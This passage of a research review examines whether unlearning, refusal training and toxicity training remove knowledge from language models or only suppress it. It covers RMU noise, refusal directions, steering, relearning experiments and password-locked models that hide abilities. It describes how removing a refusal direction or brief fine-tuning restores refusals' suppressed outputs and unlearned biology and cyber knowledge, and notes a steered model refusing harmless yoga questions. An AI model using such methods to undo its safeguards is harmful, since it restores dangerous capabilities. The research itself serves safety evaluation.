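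Researchers have compared the hidden states of Zephyr 7B before and after RMU on prompts about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. The two models' states were similar in early layers. From the target layer on, they differed sharply and the RMU model's states became much larger, and its replies were gibberish. RMU seemed to work mainly by adding a large constant vector to the states whenever an unwanted subject came up. When the researchers estimated this vector for each subject and projected it out, the model wrote coherently again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

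This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge had survived under the noise. The researchers removed the same directions for every question, and doing that cannot supply the answers to more than a thousand different questions. The percentages may still somewhat overstate what the model knows, because a coherent model can rule out implausible options without knowing the answer, while one that writes gibberish can hardly choose between the four options.

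But noise alone doesn't explain the ability that the repair failed to restore. The repaired model sometimes gave fluent but wrong answers. When asked for a mutation that makes a virus resistant to a drug, it answered that none was known, although the original model had named one. RMU therefore probably both diverts the computation and damages some of the machinery behind it. The damage may come from changes to the vectors that feed-forward units write. A unit that used to contribute facts about biology may now write noise, and removing the noise doesn't bring the facts back. A first check of this idea was inconclusive. The estimated directions may also have been slightly wrong, so that the projection left some noise or removed something useful, so the unrecovered ability is only an upper limit on what RMU destroyed.

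The small amount of retraining RMU models need is consistent with this explanation, since training a model to stop adding noise should take far less data than teaching it a subject. So is a sample from Kim and colleagues, in which an RMU model was asked to name an invented author born in Tokyo. It gave the correct name, Takashi Nakamura, and then broke down into repetition.

This noise makes RMU's depth score of 0.67 harder to interpret. Patching RMU's states into the original model would also transfer the noise, so some of the apparent erasure could be damage from it. Recomputing the score after projecting the noise out would show how much.

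### Toxic language and refusal

Two 2024 studies found similar diversions in models trained to behave well. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues identified feed-forward units in GPT-2 medium that promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one such unit's vector from a late hidden state lowered the average toxicity of the model's replies to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. The team then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one continuation to another, and toxicity fell to 0.208.

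The training hardly changed the toxic units, and all the weights stayed almost parallel to their old values, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But many small changes across the layers shifted the hidden states so that they activated these units less. When the researchers reactivated the units, the model became toxic again. That alone is weak evidence that DPO left the ability in place, because the units directly raise the logits of swear words and would probably do so in any state. The nearly unchanged weights are better evidence. The researchers call the shift an "offset", but in this report's terms it is a diversion, because it acts inside the network and not as a constant added to the logits.

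*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing this direction from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. As with RMU, removing one direction cannot supply the content of the replies, so chat training must have taught the models when to refuse without removing their ability to write those replies.

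Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests, and found distinct directions for them. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, but removing directions left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Recognising harm and acting on it are thus separate steps, much like reading a text and writing it, so a model may still recognise a request as harmful when its refusal has been suppressed.

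### More toxic text, easier steering

Steering works best if the model represents a property along a direction it doesn't use for anything else. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this depends on the training data. They define the entanglement of a feature with direction v_i as the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j. They trained tiny models with four-dimensional hidden states on 12 kinds of sequences, so the directions had to overlap. Sequences that were rare in the training data had the most entangled directions, and adding more of them reduced the overlap.

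The team then trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Probes for toxicity became slightly more accurate with more 4chan text. To make the models less toxic, the team steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, along with the loss on ordinary text, which shows how much the steering damaged the model:

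| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the model trained without it. With steering, it was much less toxic. The fairest comparison is between models with similar loss. At a loss of about 2.85, the model trained on toxic text was much less toxic on ToxiGen but not on RealToxicityPrompts, so the advantage depends on the test. The advantage also shrank when toxic text made up more than 10% of the data.

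All these models learned to write the toxic text as well as read it. Wang and colleagues found that masked training on toxic posts gave better probes than ordinary training, and masked training might also give a cleaner direction for steering. Applying the same steering to a SLUNG model would test this. If the steering worked as well on that model, developers could get its benefit without first teaching the model to write toxic text.

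### Moving a probe's answer into the output

Steering can also test whether a model can use a misaligned answer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states: a knowledge probe that predicts the correct option and a prediction probe that predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a subspace. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 degrees in later layers, which is about the angle between random subspaces.

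The researchers then moved each hidden state just far enough for the prediction probe's scores to match the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's weight vectors, and s_know and s_pred are the knowledge and prediction probes' scores for the options. Everything outside the prediction subspace stays the same. In practice, the team tuned how strongly to amplify the knowledge scores.

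Changing activations in six layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B improved only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. So even when a probe can find the answer, moving that answer into the directions that predict the model's choice doesn't always change the choice. On tests of school and university knowledge, the probes were hardly more accurate than the models' own answers, so there was almost nothing to correct.

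The prediction subspace was still 65 to 70 degrees from the answer letters' rows in the unembedding matrix, so the method does not simply raise those letters' logits. The later layers evidently turned the change into an answer, which means that part of the path was intact.

It is less clear that the models had known the answers. The knowledge probe was trained on correct answers, and the intervention transfers its predictions to the output. In BBQ, a test for social bias, "undetermined" is correct for about half the questions, but Llama chose it in at most 27% of cases. A probe can learn from the training examples that this option is often right, and a constant correction to the logits might achieve part of the same gain. The weak transfer between tests also suggests that the probes partly learn patterns specific to each test. Directions from TruthfulQA helped on BBQ questions about age,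 but many other combinations helped little or made results worse. In free-form answers to TruthfulQA, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

### When an intervention fails

If steering doesn't restore an output, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction, layer or position. The steering may also have been too weak, or so strong that the model could no longer write coherently. With the strongest steering, the loss of the OLMo model trained on 10% toxic text rose from 2.62 to 3.23. Later layers may also undo the change, and editing a few directions won't work if the information is spread over many, which may have been the case in Peng and Nuchged's speech models.

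A patch can also fail because the layers after it can no longer use the feature it supplies, even if it supplies that feature perfectly. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, one method resets some of a network's layers, and afterwards no patch restored the forgotten class. They take this as proof of deletion, but the reset layers may be unable to use features that earlier layers still compute. A new probe trained on the layers before the reset ones would show whether the features were still there.

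A failed intervention is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same intervention has worked in a similar model known to have it. Even then, the failure rules out only the kind of block the intervention would have removed.

For masked names, researchers could use a direction that makes a model write a person's name instead of a pronoun. They would compute the direction from other people's names, so that it could not contain "Roshni Rahman", and add it just before the reply to a question that describes her without naming her. If the masked model then gave her name and a model that had never read about her did not, masking would have blocked an answer that the masked model could still retrieve. If the masked model wrote another plausible name, the direction would have restored the habit of naming people, but the link from her description to her name would probably be missing.

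## Fine-tuning: how little training restores the output

A steering experiment can fail because the researcher picked the wrong direction. Fine-tuning largely avoids this problem, since gradient descent can search all the weights for a change that restores the output. But because fine-tuning can change any weight, it can also teach the model an answer it lacked. Fast recovery suggests that the output was blocked, and slow recovery suggests that the representation was missing, but only if the training did not itself supply the missing knowledge.

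*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that restoring a suppressed output depends on the training text. Its experiments used a model that had memorised a secret, then edited the weights to suppress that secret. Training on the secret raised its probability above 0.9 within one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. Training on background text without the secret left its probability below 0.0026 for all fifty steps.

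The paper takes the secret's fast return as proof that it was still in the model, and a probe did still detect it. The step counts alone are much weaker evidence. The unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps on the same test, so the scale is too coarse to be useful. A few training steps might also be enough to teach a short secret to a model that had never seen it.

### Measuring the head start

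Researchers have three ways to check that the training did not supply the answer. They can train on some items and test on others that nobody could infer from them. They can give the same training to a model that never had the material. Or they can limit which parameters may change, so that training has little room to store anything new.

With a never-trained model for comparison, a simple measure of the head start is

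relearning ratio = training the suppressed model needs / training the never-trained model needs

Both models have to reach the same score, each using its own best learning rate. A ratio near 0 means the suppressed model kept most of what it needs, and a ratio near 1 means it has no advantage over the other model.

Suppose the goal is to name the right author in half of all answers to questions that only describe the author. The numbers in this table are invented:

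| Model | Examples needed for the suppressed authors | Relearning ratio | Examples needed for brand-new authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Model A | 40 | 0.05 | 800 |
| Model B | 720 | 0.9 | 800 |
| Model C | 800 | 1 | 3,200 |

Model A has almost certainly kept the names, because 40 examples teach the other models very little. Model B probably lacks them. Model C also seems to lack them, judging by its ratio, but it needs four times as many examples as the others to learn anything new. It relearns the suppressed authors faster than it normally learns, so it has probably kept some knowledge of them.

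The ratio doesn't work when the test uses held-out items, because a never-trained model may never reach the target. It is then better to give all models the same amount of training and compare their scores:

recovered share = (suppressed − never-trained) / (original − never-trained)

Suppose the suppressed model scores 70%, the never-trained one 30% and the original 80%. The recovered share is then (70 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 80%.

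Neither measure is exact, because a model's training history affects how it responds to unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned the same four datasets in one of four orders, then unlearned one dataset by the same procedure. The results differed with the order. A ratio of 0.9 or 1.1 could therefore reflect the order of training rather than what the model kept.

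### Nine rows of the output matrix

One repair changes only 36,864 of the 8 billion parameters in Qwen3-8B, which leaves little room for new learning. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked the model questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. When it had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing (11.1%). But when a linear probe predicted the answer from the hidden state just before the model responded, its prediction, rounded to the nearest whole number, was right about 96% of the time.

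The probe's direction was almost at right angles to the digits' rows in the unembedding matrix. Across all layers, the cosine was at most 0.032 and averaged 0.016, about the same as for random directions (0.013). A probe for the token the model was about to write reached 0.115, so a value this low isn't inevitable in 4,096 dimensions.

Garcia then trained only the nine rows for the digits and left every layer unchanged. The table gives accuracy when the model has to choose one of the nine digits:

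| Task | Before | After changing nine rows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting things in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% |
| Counting letters | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Measuring the length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% |
| Adding single digits | 93.3% | 100.0% |

In ordinary use, where the model could generate any token, its counting accuracy fell from 7.2% before the repair to 0% after it. The repair improved how the digits ranked relative to one another, but spaces, line breaks and other tokens still ranked above them. When Garcia allowed the repaired model to generate only digits, accuracy rose to 59.2%.

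Part of the problem is that the digits' rows are shorter than most, which makes it harder for their logits to rank first. Tripling the rows' length, without any training, raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as the model's accuracy among the nine digits in the same test (26.8%). Longer rows let the digits outrank other tokens but did not help the model choose the right digit. The counting failure therefore comes from both something close to an offset against all digits and a misalignment between the count and the individual digits.

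Since the layers stayed frozen, the count must already have been in the final hidden state, but the repair establishes nothing more. Training nine rows of the output matrix on labelled counts is in effect training a nine-way linear probe, so the rows may have learned to decode a signal that the model had never used for answering.

Two further results support this reading. Training the same rows on arithmetic for 3,000 steps did not improve counting. When the rows were trained on everyday counting questions, the model scored 18.0% on the artificial passages, slightly below the unrepaired model's 20.7%. If the model had only been blocked from giving a finished answer, the repair should have depended less on the exact task and wording.

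Changing the attention layers worked much better in ordinary use. Garcia added small trainable matrices to these layers, with 7.67 million parameters, and the model then answered correctly in 83.1% of freely written replies to a mixture of tasks. This is weaker evidence about what the original model could do, because training so many parameters could also have improved the counting itself, and a probe on the last layer did become more accurate.

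Restoring the output by training one part of a model does not show that the fault was in that part. In a single-run comparison on counting, training only the feed-forward networks gave 96.0% correct replies, and training the attention layers gave 63.5%. Garcia attributes the feed-forward result to a general gain in ability, because the correct digit still ranked low when read with the logit lens.

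Researchers can also restore the output by training a few parameters scattered across the whole network. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap that full fine-tuning closes. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. They cannot store the answers to a large test, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. This is harder to show for masked names, because 200 bytes can store several names, so the test would need hundreds of names to rule out that the training supplied them.

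### Facts that the training leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed the best-known experiment with held-out facts. They chose facts that can't be used to guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They defined the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

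For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. It stayed high even when the unlearning was strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge. The recovery is strong evidence of blocked output, because the 628 retraining questions did not contain the recovered answers.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scores 60%, a model that guesses among four options scores about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score.

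Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birth years, taught the model these birth years by fine-tuning, and then applied the same unlearning methods. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after retraining, so its recovery rate would be at least 31%. After the same correction, these two methods appear to have removed nearly everything that the test could detect, although they had only hidden what the model learned in pretraining.

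Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, experiments on invented people may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Relearning results for masking, too, might not carry over from the invented authors in TOFU to a name from pretraining.

In a stress test, Deeb and Roger blocked a model's output in a known part of the network. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was right 98% of the time. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, and retraining on other unlearned birthdays brought it back to 83%. Accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep had fallen to 82%, so the retraining removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups.

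Retraining on some facts seems to work because it weakens a general tendency not to answer. It may fail if each fact is hidden in a different place, as Deeb and Roger point out, so a negative result is hard to interpret. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used a method called JensUn to make a model unlearn five topics, then retrained it on two of them. The model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 after 1,000. Either missing knowledge or a separate block for each topic would explain these results. Giving a never-trained model the same training would show whether even the nine answers were more than guesses.

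### Recovery from unrelated text

Held-out facts still come from the same subject as the training facts, but sometimes training on unrelated data is enough. Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) found that this could almost completely restore what two unlearning methods, one of them RMU, had suppressed. The Wikipedia articles that undid Circuit Breaking had no such effect on models that had never learned the subject.

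*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a simple explanation, based on networks that encode logical clauses. Erasing a clause often left the weights close to their old values. Later training on unrelated clauses moved the weights along almost the same line as the erasure had, but mostly back toward those old values. Such a small change is easy to reverse by accident, whatever the new text is about.

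The form of the fine-tuning text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned language models on harmless text that doesn't overlap with the target and identifies syntax as the cause of recovery. If a model has merely learned to avoid a certain kind of sentence, fine-tuning it on such sentences with other content could be enough to bring the old content back. For a masked name, training on sentences such as "The author's full name is" might restore more than training on a long text about novels.

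### Abilities behind a password

Researchers can test the inference on models known to have the hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One 7-billion-parameter programming model imitated the poor code of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password.

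On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and this mostly held even when each area had its own password. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so recovery this fast is good evidence that the ability was blocked rather than missing.

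These locks are probably easier to remove than most, because the models had just practised the hidden ability and the rule for hiding it was simple. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small models from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had first learned the task and then learned to hide it.

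So the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the output can vary by a factor of four between models that all have the ability. This weakens the argument that the model trained with medical words masked lacked medical knowledge because it needed three times as many tokens to catch up as the model treated with RMU. A threefold difference could arise even if both models had the knowledge. The comparison is loose, since the toy models had 18 million parameters and the medical ones 1.8 billion. The masked model's failure on multiple-choice exams is better evidence that it lacked medical knowledge.

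*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) continued this work with a new way of building password-locked models. Fine-tuning again worked best. Putting examples in the prompt or prewriting the start of the reply helped somewhat, but steering did not, even though the models were built to have the ability.

### Counting bits instead of examples

One example can carry much more information than another, so the number of examples is a rough measure of how much training taught. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Before each update, they record the model's loss on the next answer. Added together, these losses give the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who has the same model and trains it in the same way. From this they subtract what the finished model would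 need for an equal number of new answers:

EDL = Σ_i loss_i − n · L_test

Here EDL is the excess description length, n is the number of training examples and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models start at 8 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after 100 examples (again with invented numbers). The first drops to 1 bit after only five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 8 + 95 × 1 − 100 = 35 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 4.5 bits, so its EDL is 350 bits. The first model had much less to learn, although both improved by the same amount.

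*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the ability. But Donoway and colleagues warn that a quick early improvement may also come from learning the format of the answers. A low EDL is not enough evidence either, because a model that memorises unrelated facts gets no better at new ones and its EDL stays near zero. Only a large gain on new examples combined with a low EDL suggests that the ability was already there.

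### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied relearning to many unlearning methods and classified the results. They ask whether the damage extends to text that the model should have kept, and whether brief fine-tuning restores the forgotten text. This gives four regimes. The examples below are from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, after 50 or 100 successive unlearning requests. Each cell gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning:

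| Regime | Method | Text to forget | Text to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, limited wider damage | NPO | 78.9 → 51.0 → 82.7% | 65.5 → 52.3 → 65.5% |
| Reversible, wide damage | Raising the loss, low learning rate | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0% | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, wide damage | Raising the loss, high learning rate | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1% | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8% |
| Irreversible, limited wider damage | WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5% | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5% |

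The two middle rows look similar after unlearning, because both models have almost stopped working. Only relearning separates them by accuracy. Xu and colleagues looked for earlier signs in the hidden states, using four measures:

- PCA similarity compares the main direction in which the states vary before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift measures how far the average state moves in the plane of the original model's two main directions.
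- Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs and ranges from 0 to 1.
- Fisher information measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

They also averaged the PCA shift over all layers to get a single distance. After unlearning by raising the loss, this distance was 11.5 at the low learning rate and 133 at the high one, and it predicted which model would recover. It predicts recovery less well across methods. A model with a distance of 31.7 regained 65.7% accuracy on the forgotten text after training on unrelated data, while the WAGLE model in the table, with a distance of 26.0, reached only 31.5%.

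One reason to expect such exceptions is that the distance depends only on the average state. Adding the same large vector to every state would increase the distance without removing any information, and RMU does almost exactly this on unwanted subjects.

Recovery depended strongly on the relearning text. For one model whose accuracy had fallen to 0%, Xu and colleagues varied both the type of text and its amount, as a share of the size of the forgotten set:

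| Amount of text | Forgotten text | Text to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Rewording the prompt, adding five examples to it, trying a jailbreak, and storing the weights at lower precision each left accuracy at 0.03% or less. A model can therefore fail to improve with all of these methods, which involve no further training, and still recover after a little fine-tuning.

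But it is unclear how much of this recovery was specific to the forgotten documents. They were scientific abstracts and computer code, and the model had also lost its ability to handle other text. Training on unrelated text probably repaired its general command of English and code, which would help with the forgotten documents even if the model retained nothing specific to them. In several runs, relearning on the forgotten text also raised accuracy above the original level, as in the NPO example. The simplest explanation is that the model learned from the text it was then tested on, though Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can sharpen useful features.

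Comparison with a model retrained without the documents would settle how much a good general starting point contributes to the recovery, but Xu and colleagues consider retraining at this scale prohibitively expensive. Without that comparison, their results are strong evidence that the models were easy to repair, but weaker evidence that the models had kept what was in those documents.

Developers want unlearning to cause irreversible forgetting without widespread damage to the model, but this result was very rare. It did not occur in the main experiments, where training on a tenth of the forgotten text was enough for recovery. It occurred only with WAGLE, on three models, and only when the relearning data excluded the forgotten text. Even then, accuracy on the text the models were supposed to retain fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible",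 but training on a few of the forgotten documents might well reverse it.

### Slow recovery without missing knowledge

The irreversible cases with wide damage show why slow recovery can mislead. These models failed to relearn not only the text to forget but also the text to keep, which nobody had tried to remove. Unlearning had left their weights in a state from which brief training could restore little. They are an extreme version of Model C in the invented example, and their failure to recover is not evidence that unlearning found and deleted particular knowledge.

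RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger retrained such a model with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings, it did as well on held-out questions as the original model did after fine-tuning. A researcher who tried only one unsuitable learning rate could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

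An unlearned model can even be slower to learn the material than a model that was never trained on it, as the extra training steps against medical text showed. *UNO* (2025) found both faster and slower learning in image generators. The researchers took unlearned models and a model retrained without the forgotten class, and trained each for 50 updates on 20 pictures of that class. With celebrity photographs, every unlearned model then produced the class more often than the retrained one, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept some information about it. They all produced it less often when the class was a handwritten digit. Since an unlearned model can't hold less information about a class than a model never trained on it, the unlearning must have made the digits harder to learn or to produce. These were single runs with 128 generated pictures per measurement, so the size of the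 effect is uncertain.
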